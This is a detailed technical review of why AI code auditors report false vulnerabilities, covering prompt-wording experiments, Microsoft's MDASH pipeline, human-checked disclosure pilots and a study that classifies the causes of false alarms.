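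Newer models tend towards the answer "vulnerable". In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 60% of 150 samples, Claude Opus 4.7 64.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 68.7%. The false-positive rate, the share of safe samples that a model flagged, ranged from 15% to 46% across the frontier models. The paper attributes this to training data that contains too many examples of vulnerabilities. This is plausible, but it remains a conjecture until someone changes the training data and measures the effect.

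In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the 435 vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's test set and their 435 safe counterparts, and varied only the wording of the prompt. A neutral prompt asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable. One pair of prompts asked the model either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations. Another pair said that an automated analysis had marked the code either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE".

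For each pair of wordings, the table shows how many percentage points higher a model's share of flagged functions was under the more alarming wording. A negative number means the share was lower.

| Model | "Identify violations": vulnerable code | "Identify violations": safe code | "Marked VULNERABLE": vulnerable code | "Marked VULNERABLE": safe code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.9 | +23.4 | +28.1 | +32.4 |
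| GPT-5.2 | +11.5 | +13.8 | −9.3 | −10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +5.6 | +7.6 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +22.0 | +19.7 | +25.4 | +20.3 |

Asking for violations made every model flag more code than asking about compliance did. It raised recall by an average of 16.1 percentage points over the neutral prompt, but false alarms rose too. Across all the models and wordings, each one-point rise in the share of vulnerable code flagged came with a rise of about one point in the share of safe code flagged, so precision stayed near 50%. The prompts changed how readily the models answered "vulnerable" but hardly affected their ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code.

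A reassuring sentence in the prompt, about how correctly identifying safe code prevents delays from false alarms, had the opposite effect and lowered recall by an average of 25.4 points compared with the neutral prompt. GPT-5.2 was unusual in that it flagged less code when told that a tool had already marked it vulnerable.

Shahriar and colleagues argue that an earlier warning should not lead a reviewer to find flaws in safe code, even if the warning is useful information and a good reason to look harder. They also checked nine vulnerable functions that GPT-5.2 had called safe until a prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer, which made this model more likely to flag code as vulnerable. Only two of its nine new explanations identified the real flaw, and five were clearly wrong. But the experiment limited explanations to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning.

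These shifts also affect how reliable the paired tests are as evidence. Cichoń and Dmitruk used a single prompt that cast the model as a security vulnerability analyst, and a different one might have produced fewer flags on repaired code. The problem is common in this field. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. They found that results could depend on the exact wording of a prompt in more than a fifth of the papers, and that more than a fifth generalised from one model to others without support.

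Longer instructions don't reliably reduce false reports, and what the instructions ask for probably matters more than their length. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which tested whether models could tell if programs met written requirements, not whether they were secure, found that detailed prompts could make models report faults in correct code. By contrast, Galea Curmi and Wilde's detailed prompt, which warned against false alarms, lowered the false-report rate for three of four models.

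### Whether stronger models judge better

There is limited evidence that these weaknesses belong to particular models and will disappear as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6 solved Fort's list example after a long run of earlier Claude models had failed. But the paired tests on single functions show no sign of a large improvement. GPT-4 got about 13% of PrimeVul pairs right in 2024, and the newer models in the 2026 repeat scored between 7% and 18%. The two tests used different settings, so small differences between their scores are not meaningful.

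A better method seems likely to help models judge many of these pairs correctly. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a multi-agent system that reached 64% on PrimeVul by first writing out a contract for how the code should behave. Models may still have little room to improve if the functions don't contain the answer, and nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs.

The strongest evidence of progress comes from agents that review changes in a real project. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents on 265 code changes that introduced a vulnerability, each paired with a fixed version. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0% of the flaws, Grok 4.6 78.1%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 59.2%. None of the four reported the original flaw in any of the fixed versions.

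Yet when the agents reviewed the fixed version, their average number of findings per scan fell by only 13% for Opus 5.5 and by 4–6% for the other three. An agent can therefore recognise a particular repair and still report almost as many other problems in the same change. Some of the remaining findings may be real, so these figures do not measure false alarms.

Asking an agent to look for a particular weakness is a harder test of restraint. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) gave 27 models a description of a type of flaw and access to a full repository from just before or just after the flaw was fixed. Models that were good at finding the vulnerable files could still name files without justification after the fix. The results may differ from the code-review study's partly because the prompt suggested there was something to find, though the tasks and models also differed.

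Access to more of the program can also make an auditor too trusting. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, gave coding agents entire repositories and asked about memory errors in C and C++. The agents tended to judge code safe and missed real flaws. In one Linux Bluetooth function, the program could use an object after another part of the code had made it invalid. Codex and Claude Code, both running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, called the function safe in all three of their runs. They assumed the object was still valid because the program had released a lock correctly.

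Zhao and colleagues think a model accepts a protection as soon as it can produce a fluent reason for it. Their system has the model decide only which guards and dangerous operations in a list are real. A proof checker then tests whether a guard covers each operation, and a final step weighs the checker's result against the model's output. For double frees, in which a program releases the same memory twice, the system raised recall from 21% to 41%.

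## The view that findings are reported before they are tested

On this view, the auditor's mistake is to report suspicions before testing them. It may generate any number of suspicions, provided that a later stage tries to refute each one before a maintainer has to read it. A wrong first guess about `export_invoice` does little harm if that stage catches it.

### Why a noisy search can be acceptable

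Later stages examine only what the search produced. They can throw out a false suspicion but can't recover a flaw the search missed, so the search should err on the side of suspicion.

Suppose a search of a large application produces 1,000 candidate flaws, 100 of them real. Two checks follow, and each keeps 90% of the real flaws it receives and rejects 90% of the false ones.

| Point in the process | Real | False | Precision |
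|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one check | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| After two checks | 81 | 9 | 90% |

Two mediocre checks turn a list of candidate flaws that is 90% false into one that is 90% real, though they also discard 19% of the real flaws. Each check multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by *r*/*f*, where *r* is the share of real flaws it keeps and *f* is the share of false candidates it lets through. If *r* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1, each check multiplies the odds by 9, so they go from 1:9 to 1:1 and then to 9:1.

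This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If the 90 false candidates that survive the first check are all handlers under `/admin`, and the second model also overlooks the router, it will pass all 90 and precision will stay near 50%. A model that rechecks its own work is especially likely to repeat its mistakes. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, false reports remained after each model rechecked its own findings.

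Telling a second model what the first one found may also sway it, as an earlier verdict swayed Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment. A harness can instead instruct the second model to argue against the finding, but that might make it dismiss real flaws.

### A pipeline from threat model to working test

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes a system codenamed MDASH that applies this idea. In five stages, it coordinates more than 100 specialised agents running on several models.

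The first stage, prepare, indexes the code and analyzes past changes to work out the threat model and the attack surface (the places where an outsider can interact with the program). For the invoice application, it should list the routes and mark those under `/admin` as administrator-only.

GitHub's Security Lab starts its AI audits of web software in a similar way. The lab's Peter Stöckli said in an interview (Zorz, 2026, *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*) that its agents list a program's components, entry points and user actions, along with what the developers intended for most of them. A library may have a function that runs commands because that is the library's purpose. Stöckli would call the function a vulnerability only if running commands were an unintended side effect, and an exploitable one only if untrusted data could reach it. The lab's researchers rarely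 discard the agents' lists but sometimes add information from other sources.

In MDASH's scan stage, auditor agents search the code and record candidate findings, each with a hypothesis and some evidence. `export_invoice` would probably be among them. Stöckli thinks models are especially good at noticing inconsistencies, such as an access check that one endpoint lacks but similar ones have. Comparing endpoints could also help here, because if none of the handlers under `/admin` checks permissions, the developers probably put the check somewhere else.

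In the validate stage, a second group of agents, the debaters, argue for and against each finding, including whether an attacker can reach the code and whether the flaw is exploitable. To refute the finding on `export_invoice`, a debater would have to cite the `require_admin` line and show that no other route leads to the function.

Debaters use a call graph, a map of which functions call each other, to check whether code can be reached. If the graph leaves out the router's reference to `export_invoice`, the function looks unreachable, and the debaters might dismiss the real flaw in the version with the extra `/reports` address.

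Microsoft uses one strong model for the hardest reasoning, cheaper models for much of the debating, and a second strong model for an independent opinion. Using different models should make shared mistakes less common, though models from different companies may still learn to make the same ones. Microsoft gives a finding more credence if a debating model tries to refute it and fails.

Next, the dedupe stage merges findings that describe the same flaw, such as those that a single patch would fix. If a developer deleted the `require_admin` line, auditors might report every handler under `/admin` separately, although restoring that line would fix them all.

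Finally, the prove stage tries to build an input that triggers the flaw and runs the program on it. For C and C++ code, it can use AddressSanitizer, which detects invalid memory accesses as the program runs. MDASH merges duplicates before this stage, which avoids building several tests for one flaw.

Engineers can also write plugins that supply facts a model would otherwise lack, such as which parts of Windows trust each other and what rules govern its locks. One plugin can construct log files for CLFS, a Windows logging component. According to Microsoft, many findings about CLFS look interesting until someone tries to build a log file that triggers them.

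### What Microsoft has published about MDASH

The only false-positive figure reported with these results comes from a small test on StorageDrive, a private device driver that Microsoft uses in job interviews for security researchers. The driver contains 21 planted flaws, and in one run MDASH found all of them with no false positives.

This is a good result, but 21 correct findings are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If each finding had an independent 13% chance of being false, an auditor would still get 21 right in a row about one time in twenty. The driver also has unusually many flaws. Most production software has far more safe code for each vulnerability, and so more opportunities for false alarms.

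Microsoft's other figures measure recall. MDASH scanned old versions of two Windows components for flaws that the company had confirmed over five years, and found 96% of the 28 in `clfs.sys` and all seven in `tcpip.sys`. It also scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, where it received the code and a general description of each vulnerability. Every CyberGym task contained a real flaw, so the score doesn't measure how often MDASH would report a flaw in code that has none.

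In May 2026 Microsoft also announced 16 vulnerabilities that its engineers had found in Windows with MDASH, four of them rated Critical. The announcement gives no count of the candidates that engineers examined and rejected. Microsoft's later account, *Beyond the benchmark*, lists ten more vulnerabilities but gives no false-positive rate. Nobody can calculate MDASH's precision on Windows from these lists, although a pipeline of this kind should improve precision more than anything else.

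The later account gives more detail on real flaws that the pipeline fails to find or confirm. By then MDASH had reached 96.5% on CyberGym, with any crash it produced counted as a success, and had failed on 52 tasks. The scan stage missed the intended flaw in eight of them. In ten, it found the flaw but the validate stage rejected it as a false positive. In the other 34, the prove stage couldn't produce a working test.

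Ten wrong rejections in about 1,500 tasks is a small number, but the true number may be higher. The score also counts crashes from flaws other than the intended one, and such a crash could hide a wrong rejection.

One of the ten shows how the validate stage can reject a real bug because the finding is vague. The scan stage had correctly identified a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released, but it described only a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" the memory. The validate stage found no way this could happen and rejected the finding. When Microsoft repeated the task with newer models, GPT-5.5 identified the line that called the cleanup function and the memory the function released, which gave the validate stage a specific path to check.

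Newer models in the first three stages solved 19 of the 52 failed tasks, mainly because their findings were more precise. Using GPT-5.5 for the prove stage as well raised this to 21, and GPT-5.5-cyber solved 23.

Microsoft attributes most of the earlier rise in MDASH's score to the prepare and scan stages. Its engineers improved the call graph, the list of places where untrusted data enters, and the distinction between code under audit and code that only provides context. These changes give later stages better information about the program, so the gains are at least as good evidence that auditors lack context as that findings need stricter testing.

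### Ninety-nine reports to six projects

GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (November 2026) described a pilot with Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, names the projects as AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty.

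A Microsoft model called MAI Cyber did the first scan, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that the problems were real and worked out how to fix them before anyone contacted the maintainers. The team spent about two days on each project.

By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities and released 14 of the fixes to users. An ImageMagick maintainer said that understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and found that the validated advice made the work much faster. A Netty maintainer said that the bottleneck was now the time maintainers had to fix flaws, rather than finding them.

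A maintainer who fixes a reported vulnerability has presumably accepted that something was wrong, so at least 55 of the reports probably had merit. It isn't clear how many of the other 44 the maintainers had rejected and how many they hadn't dealt with yet. Some of the discarded findings were duplicates, so the fall from thousands to 99 doesn't measure how many false alarms the scan raised.

Microsoft also used MDASH on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) counts 38 merged fixes from those reports and 33 CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. The evidence of harm is strongest for eight flaws, because the researchers demonstrated attacks that used them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

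People did the final checking in both the six-project pilot and GitHub's Security Lab, so their results are weak evidence of how well models would filter findings alone. Stöckli credits the lab's 95% fix rate to a combination of manual checks, working demonstrations and help with the repair. The rate may be high partly because the lab makes flaws easy to fix.

Human review is also hard to scale up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that six months of scanning produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, but people had been able to review only about 6,000 of them.

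### Filtering the warnings of conventional scanners

Conventional scanners overwhelmed developers with false alarms long before people used language models to audit code. To avoid missing flaws, many of these tools treat a path through a program as possible unless they can rule it out. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, cite earlier studies in which more than 95% of null-pointer warnings from the scanners CodeQL and Infer were false in large projects such as the Linux kernel.

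Du and colleagues tested whether language models could remove such warnings at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. They used 433 warnings that the company's scanner, BkCheck, had raised about its advertising software between September 2024 and June 2025. Developers had judged each warning by hand and other reviewers had checked their decisions, which left 105 real bugs and 328 false alarms. All the warnings were about null pointers, out-of-bounds array access, or division by zero.

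The researchers compared models working alone, models with more elaborate prompts, and combinations of models with conventional analysis. One combination, LLM4PFA, removed 94–98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and kept recall high. LLM4PFA uses conventional analysis to extract the conditions that must hold along a path from source to sink. An agent then reads the surrounding code to judge whether those conditions can all hold at once. Du helped develop this method, so replication by other researchers would be useful.

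A filter that removed 94–98% of the false alarms among these 433 warnings would leave between 7 and 20 false alarms. If it also kept all 105 real bugs, precision would rise from 24% to between 84% and 94%. If it discarded a tenth of the real bugs, precision would still be at least 82%, but ten or eleven real bugs would be lost. The share of false alarms removed is therefore a poor measure of a filter's value without a count of the real bugs lost.

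The filters took 2.1 to 109.5 seconds per warning and cost at most 12 cents, while a developer needed 10 to 20 minutes.

Other features of the study made its task easier than filtering an AI auditor's findings. Du and colleagues left out warnings for which the surrounding code was unavailable, and missing code is a common reason for misjudging a protection. None of the three kinds of bug involves permissions. The model was also checking warnings from a tool that works very differently from a language model, so the two were less likely to make the same mistake. Even so, most methods had the least success with null pointers, which accounted for about half of the scanner's warnings at Tencent. Long stretches of code and chains of dependent conditions also caused errors.

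How many real flaws a filter loses depends heavily on what it does with findings it can neither confirm nor rule out. A cautious filter dismisses a finding only after showing that the dangerous path is impossible. MDASH's validate stage can reject a finding because it couldn't confirm a path, which is how it lost the use-after-free. In the invoice application, a cautious filter would keep the finding on `export_invoice` until it had traced every route to the function and found `require_admin` in front of each. A filter that requires a confirmed path would drop the finding unless it found a route without that check. Both filters reach the right answer if they trace every route. If they miss some, the cautious filter leaves more false alarms, while the one that requires a confirmed path loses more real flaws.

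Tencent's human reviewers follow the cautious rule. If a developer dismisses a warning, a second person must examine it, and warnings that reviewers can't settle go to more senior staff. An AI filter could likewise dismiss only the findings it can refute and pass the uncertain ones to a person, though this would save less labour.

### What a working test proves

A working test, often called a proof of concept, seems to settle whether a finding is real. Whether it does depends on where the test begins. An agent could write these two tests for the finding on `export_invoice`:

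```python
# Test 1: a visitor who has not logged in sends a web request
response = visitor.get("/admin/invoices/17/export")
assert response.status == 200

# Test 2: the test calls the function itself
assert export_invoice(17) != ""
```

Test 1 fails because the router refuses the request, which refutes the claim that a stranger can download the invoice from this address. Test 2 passes because the function returns the invoice to any code that calls it. An agent that treats a passing test as confirmation would attach a working demonstration to a false alarm, making the false alarm harder for the maintainer to dismiss.

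Test 2 shows only that the function contains no permission check, which anyone can see from its three lines. An outsider can't call a Python function inside a running web application. They have to send a request that gets past the router. A useful test must therefore begin with what the attacker can do and end with something the attacker wasn't already allowed to have. If the test logged in as an administrator, the request would succeed without revealing any flaw. The reproducible crash in curl fails the same requirement.

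A refused request is not enough to refute the finding, because the function may be reachable by another route. In the version of the application with the extra `/reports` address, Test 1 would still fail, although anyone could download the invoices through the other route. An agent would have to try every route to the function, and even that might not be enough if the router's check has a weakness like those in `@fastify/middie`.

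The test environment can also differ from the real one. Suppose a Django application relies on a web server in front of it to remove forged identity headers. An agent that runs the application alone can forge a header, log in as someone else and record a successful attack that the web server would block in the real installation.

The opposite danger is dismissing a real flaw because a test didn't trigger it. MDASH found a flaw in IKEEXT, a Windows service for encrypted connections, that let an attacker make the service release the same memory twice by sending two network packets, with no special timing. The service was vulnerable only if an administrator had configured it to accept incoming connections of a certain type, as on a typical VPN server. A tester who only started the service and sent the packets would see nothing go wrong, and might dismiss the flaw even though it allowed a stranger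 to take over the machine.

### Flaws that are hard to test

Some flaws are much easier to demonstrate than others. A memory error often makes a program crash, and AddressSanitizer can detect many of those that don't. A missing permission check causes no crash. A program that returns an invoice to the wrong person is still running as written, and a test can catch the failure only if the test's author knows who was supposed to receive the invoice. That information has to come from the threat model, so a mistake in the threat model will carry through to the test.

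Timing can also make a flaw hard to test. One of the critical flaws that MDASH found in Windows lets an attacker send packets that make the network code use memory after another part of the system has released it. Both events have to fall within a narrow window, so a test could miss the flaw many times even though it is real.

Input formats caused many of MDASH's failures on CyberGym. To reach a flaw in a program that reads fonts or PDF files, a test needs a file that is valid enough to pass the early checks but malformed in the right way. Some builds failed or ran out of time. In other cases, MDASH crashed its own copy of the program but not the benchmark's copy, because the two had different settings.

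Agents sometimes find a way around such obstacles. For a flaw in an audio decoder, GPT-5.5-cyber added code to display an important internal value and kept changing the input until that value passed 128, so it didn't need to understand the whole audio format. Microsoft still regards the prove stage as the pipeline's main bottleneck, both on the benchmark and in real use. A pipeline that reported only findings with a working test would leave out many real flaws of the kinds that are hardest to demonstrate.

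A successful test can also leave a bug's severity unclear. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) discusses a report of nearly 4,000 words sent to QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. QEMU can move a running virtual machine to another computer, a process called migration, by sending its state as a stream of data. The report included software written to alter this stream and make the receiving program shut down. Bennée, a QEMU developer, found the text persuasive but couldn't easily tell whether the problem was critical, and expected that a migration specialist would have to decide.

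## What causes false findings when they are counted

The three explanations make different predictions about a large collection of false alarms. If auditors mostly lack context, most errors should involve code they never traced. If they mostly misjudge protections, the overlooked protection should usually be in code they did trace. If they mostly report suspicions without testing them, tools that test more before reporting should raise fewer false alarms, whatever prompted the suspicions.

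*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, revised in 2026, provides counts that can be roughly compared with these predictions. The researchers tested five specialised detectors built around language models, two general coding agents and four conventional scanners. They ran each specialised detector once with the model from its original paper and once with GPT-5.4, which brought the total to 16 configurations.

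The researchers first tested the tools on 265 known vulnerabilities, 110 in C or C++ and 155 in Java. They then ran the tools on 24 live open-source projects or modules, including parts of the Linux kernel, the image software ImageMagick and the build server Jenkins. Both tests covered the same eight types of flaw: memory leaks, use of released memory, null-pointer errors, path traversal, command injection, code injection, cross-site scripting, and failure to close resources such as files. None of these is a missing permission check, so the study includes nothing directly comparable to the finding on `export_invoice`.

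### How the researchers labelled the warnings

Nobody knows in advance which warnings about a live project are real, so two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 355 warnings by hand, with at most ten from each tool on each project. They used these cases to draw up a list of causes. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent and one of the tools under test, then labelled the rest. Where a tool had raised very many warnings, the researchers sampled them, taking, for example, 300 of the 1,016 that one detector raised on the Java library RxJava. Of the 6,442 warnings labelled, 5,896 (92%) were false alarms.

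People then re-examined the causes Codex had given in 425 cases and agreed with 87.76% of them. Adjusting for how common each kind of case was, the researchers estimate that 92.52% of all the cause labels are right. Most of the mistakes were in false alarms with several contributing causes, where Codex didn't consistently follow the rules for choosing the main one.

### Two agents with very different rates

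The two general agents could open any file and run commands. Their results on the live projects were far apart.

| | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 44 | 131 |
| False alarms | 9 | 103 |
| False discovery rate, C/C++ | 9.09% | 74.07% |
| False discovery rate, Java | 31.82% | 81.82% |
| Tool calls | 1,415 | 2,702 |
| Tool calls per warning | 32.16 | 20.63 |
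| Cost per warning | $2.93 | $1.77 |

By these labels, Codex found 35 real flaws and Claude Code found 28. Codex cost more per warning but less per real flaw, about $3.70 compared with $8.30 for Claude Code.

Codex's false-alarm rates come from only 22 warnings in C and C++, two of them false, and 22 in Java, seven of them false. Two more false alarms would have doubled the C and C++ rate. Codex also labelled its own findings, along with a competitor's, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. The manual checks reduce this risk but don't remove it.

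The two tools can be compared on known vulnerabilities without relying on Codex's labels. In C and C++, Codex found 66 of the 110 known vulnerabilities and Claude Code found 65, but Codex raised 163 warnings and Claude Code raised 244. Codex seems to have been more selective, although this part of the study counted every warning that matched no known vulnerability as false, even if it described a different real vulnerability.

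Codex made more tool calls (single actions, such as opening a file or running a search) per warning than Claude Code and had a lower false discovery rate. The researchers think the extra calls help explain the lower rate, which would support the view that auditors report findings before testing them. But Claude Code made nearly twice as many calls in total, and its ratio is lower only because it reported three times as many warnings. If it had left 47 of them out of its report without any further checking, its ratio would have matched Codex's. The two agents also used different models and harnesses, and the call counts include searches for new suspected flaws as well as checks on those already found.

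A better test would vary the effort of one agent and hold everything else constant. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this by running GPT-5.6 Luna at four levels of reasoning effort to look for bugs of every kind. From the lowest level to the highest, the cost rose from $8 to $131 and the number of findings from 2,027 to 6,636, but the share of findings that matched a bug maintainers later fixed stayed between 6.5% and 7.1%. That share is a strict measure of accuracy, and a harness that uses the extra effort to refute findings could get a different result.

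### Sorting the false alarms by cause

The researchers use "program point" to mean a place in the code that matters to a flaw, such as a source, a sink, or a call that allocates memory. The table lists their eight causes of false findings. Its middle column leaves out one configuration, the detector IRIS running on GPT-4.

| Cause | All 5,896 | Without IRIS on GPT-4 (4,026) | Claude Code (103) |
|---|---|---|---|
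| Misclassified program point: takes harmless code for a dangerous operation | 63.33% | 52.01% | 41.75% |
| Truncated context: doesn't follow data across functions, files or modules | 14.60% | 19.00% | 19.42% |
| Overlooked guard: misses a check, sanitizer, initialisation or release | 9.21% | 11.50% | 18.45% |
| Wrong control flow: follows a path that the program's structure rules out | 6.80% | 9.07% | 14.56% |
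| Impossible values: follows a path that conditions or values rule out | 4.19% | 6.04% | 2.91% |
| Ignored types or data structures | 1.29% | 1.64% | 1.94% |
| Misunderstood language feature | 0.51% | 0.72% | 0.97% |
| Departed from the instructions | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.00% |

One function in a Linux audio driver has a variable called `new`. That word allocates memory in C++, so a model misclassified the variable as a pointer that might be null. The same function declares the variable as a small number, so the model already had all the code it needed to classify it correctly.

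A false report from Claude Code shows what the researchers mean by truncated context. It concerned two functions in the Linux kernel, which look like this in outline:

```text
create_cache(pool):
    allocate pool->handle_cachep
    if a later step fails: return an error    # releases nothing

zs_create_pool():
    if create_cache(pool) fails:
        zs_destroy_pool(pool)                 # releases handle_cachep
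```

Claude Code wrongly reported a memory leak in `create_cache` because the function can return early without releasing the memory it has allocated. `pool` belongs to the caller, `zs_create_pool`. When `create_cache` fails, `zs_create_pool` jumps to its error-handling code, which destroys the whole pool and releases the memory with it. Like `export_invoice`, the function looks unsafe only when it is read without the code that runs it.

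The category includes both agents that never opened the caller and agents that read it but failed to connect the two functions. Only the first group lacked context, and they could have got it by opening the caller.

One example of wrong control flow comes from the text editor Vim, which has two versions of a function that removes a scrollbar, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system. A model assumed that the first of two consecutive calls to the function ran the Haiku version and the second ran the Windows version. That can't happen, because each build of Vim contains only one of them.

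The most extreme case comes from CodeQL, a conventional scanner, which raised 4,827 warnings about unchecked NULL values in gpac, a multimedia framework of about 860,000 lines. In C, a function often returns the special value NULL when it fails, and a program that uses the result without checking may crash. CodeQL raised the warnings because it didn't account for a project-wide convention that certain calls never return NULL. A reader who doesn't know this convention has to investigate each warning instead of dismissing them all together.

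The researchers sorted 5,896 false warnings, of which only 704, across all projects, came from CodeQL. Their figures therefore include at most about a seventh of the warnings on gpac. Sampling kept one convention from dominating the results, but the case also shows that a single mistake can produce thousands of false alarms.

### Why the headline figure is misleading

The researchers gave each false alarm only one cause. They checked for a misclassified program point first, then for truncated context or wrong control flow, then for misunderstood code, and last for departures from the instructions, stopping at the first cause that applied. This is partly why the figures of 63.33% for misjudged code and 14.60% for missing context can't establish that misjudged code matters more than four times as much.

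It makes sense to check for misclassification first, because a claim about a harmless operation is wrong whatever the rest of the report says. But an alarm that involves both a misclassified point and truncated context then counts only as misclassification. The misclassification may itself result from missing context, because an auditor may have to read a function's definition in another file to learn whether it allocates memory.

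Two labellers using the scheme could assign different causes to the same mistake. Suppose an auditor reports `export_invoice` without ever opening `routes.py`. A labeller who accepts that the `id` is untrusted and the database lookup is dangerous would go on to the next step and choose "truncated context". Another might reason that input from administrators isn't an untrusted source here and stop at "misclassified program point".

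The share attributed to each cause also depends on which tools are counted. IRIS uses a model to label the sources and sinks in a project, then uses CodeQL to search for paths between them. With GPT-4, it produced 1,640 of the 3,734 misclassifications. It labelled Java's `Map.put()` as a sink, although the function only stores an item in a table in memory. A label like that can produce a warning wherever a program uses the function, so the 1,640 false alarms may come from far fewer separate mistakes. Without this configuration, the misclassified share falls to 52.01% and the share from truncated context rises to 19.00%.

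In an earlier version of the study, the two causes ranked in the opposite order. For that version, the researchers sorted by hand 363 false alarms from seven tools, with at most ten warnings per tool on each project. Truncated context caused 37.47% of them, and misidentified sources and sinks caused 19.00%. The revision changed the tools, the sample sizes and the labelling method, so no single change explains the reversal. The reversal does show that the proportions depend strongly on which tools' warnings are in the sample.

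Claude Code's own breakdown is the better guide for an agent that explores a repository by itself. Of its 103 false alarms, 43 came from misclassified points, 20 from truncated context and 19 from overlooked guards. Missing context and misjudged protections therefore caused about the same number, though the misclassified points could include cases of either. Three of Codex's nine false alarms involved overlooked guards and none involved truncated context, but nine cases are too few to show a pattern. Overlooked guards are still a widespread problem, accounting for more than 15% of the false alarms in seven of the 12 configurations that used a language model.

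The scheme classifies reports by their error rather than by the checking that came before, so it has no category for an untested suspicion. A good enough check might have stopped any of the 103 reports, including the one on `create_cache`. The counts therefore can't confirm or refute the view that auditors report too early.

### Better information and stronger models

In one experiment on the 50 known memory leaks, *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* changed only the information available to the tools, giving them complete lists of the functions each project uses to allocate and release memory.

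| Tool | Leaks found without the lists | Leaks found with them |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 34 | 45 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 48 |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 0 | 24 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |

Agents could in principle have compiled such lists themselves. In one case, a kernel function allocates a message with `nlmsg_new` and then returns without releasing it. Both agents searched the source file of more than 17,000 lines for functions that allocate memory, but neither recognised `nlmsg_new` as one.

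The experiment is good evidence that missing project knowledge causes missed flaws, but much weaker evidence about false alarms, because it measured only recall. A list that included gpac's convention would remove thousands of warnings, but a longer list of allocation functions also gives a tool more places to report a leak.

Switching to a stronger model had mixed effects. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4, IRIS's warnings fell from an average of 233 per project to 22, and the share of its false alarms caused by misclassification fell from 87.70% to 54.98%. Still, 78.73% of the remaining warnings were false. The same change increased the number of warnings on RxJava from INFERROI, which looks for resources that a program never closes, from 360 to 1,016. About 96% of INFERROI's sampled warnings across three projects were false.

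In RepoAudit, the model traces paths through the code. When GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5, the share of false alarms caused by overlooked guards fell from 13.77% to 3.54%, while the share caused by misclassification rose from 58.70% to 74.94%. The researchers conclude that a stronger model reduces errors in the step it performs, and that the design of the rest of the tool then limits the benefit. This fits IRIS, where the model mainly labels sources and sinks. It doesn't fit KNighter, where a model writes rules for a conventional scanner and misclassification stayed at 79% of false alarms after the change.

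### Permission checks in web applications

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) is an older test, but it is the closest match to the invoice example. Semgrep's researchers had two agents search 11 large open-source Python web applications for six types of flaw, then checked all 445 findings by hand. The findings were correct 14% of the time for Claude Code with Sonnet 4 (46 of 330) and 18% of the time for Codex with o4-mini (21 of 115).

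Two of the six types, authentication bypass and insecure direct object reference (IDOR), concern access. In an IDOR, a user reaches someone else's record by changing its number, as a stranger supposedly could with `export_invoice`. The agents reported 159 flaws of these two types, and 24 were real. Claude Code did better on IDOR than on any other type, with 13 real findings out of 59, but ten of the 13 came from one application. In the other applications, only three of its 49 IDOR findings were real.

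Many of the IDOR findings looked correct on first reading, but the researchers had to test most of them on a running application to be sure. The share of real findings was much lower after testing. This supports testing findings before reporting them, since even specialists couldn't tell whether these were real by reading the code.

Semgrep described some causes of the errors but didn't count how many errors each one produced. The agents lost track of data as it moved between functions and files, and failed to recognise sanitization on the server. They also had to compress their record of what they had read as it grew, which can discard details such as function names. Apparently for this reason, an agent working on one application proposed a fix that ignored an existing base class for authorization. Such an agent may have read the code for the protection and then lost it from its record,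 so the error isn't quite a lack of context or a misjudgement.

The prompt probably led to more false findings. It told the agent that someone had reported several vulnerabilities of the given type and asked it to find them all, whether or not the application had any. Experiments by Shahriar and colleagues suggest that such a claim can increase false alarms in some models. The researchers also counted as false positives suggestions to strengthen code that was already safe, though they considered these less serious.

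Precision was much higher in a later test, Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 reached 71.4% and GPT-5.5 reached 68.8%, although they found only 12.6% and 9.2% of the known flaws. The test used different programs and a detailed prompt that listed things to skip, so the rise from 14% doesn't measure how much models improved.

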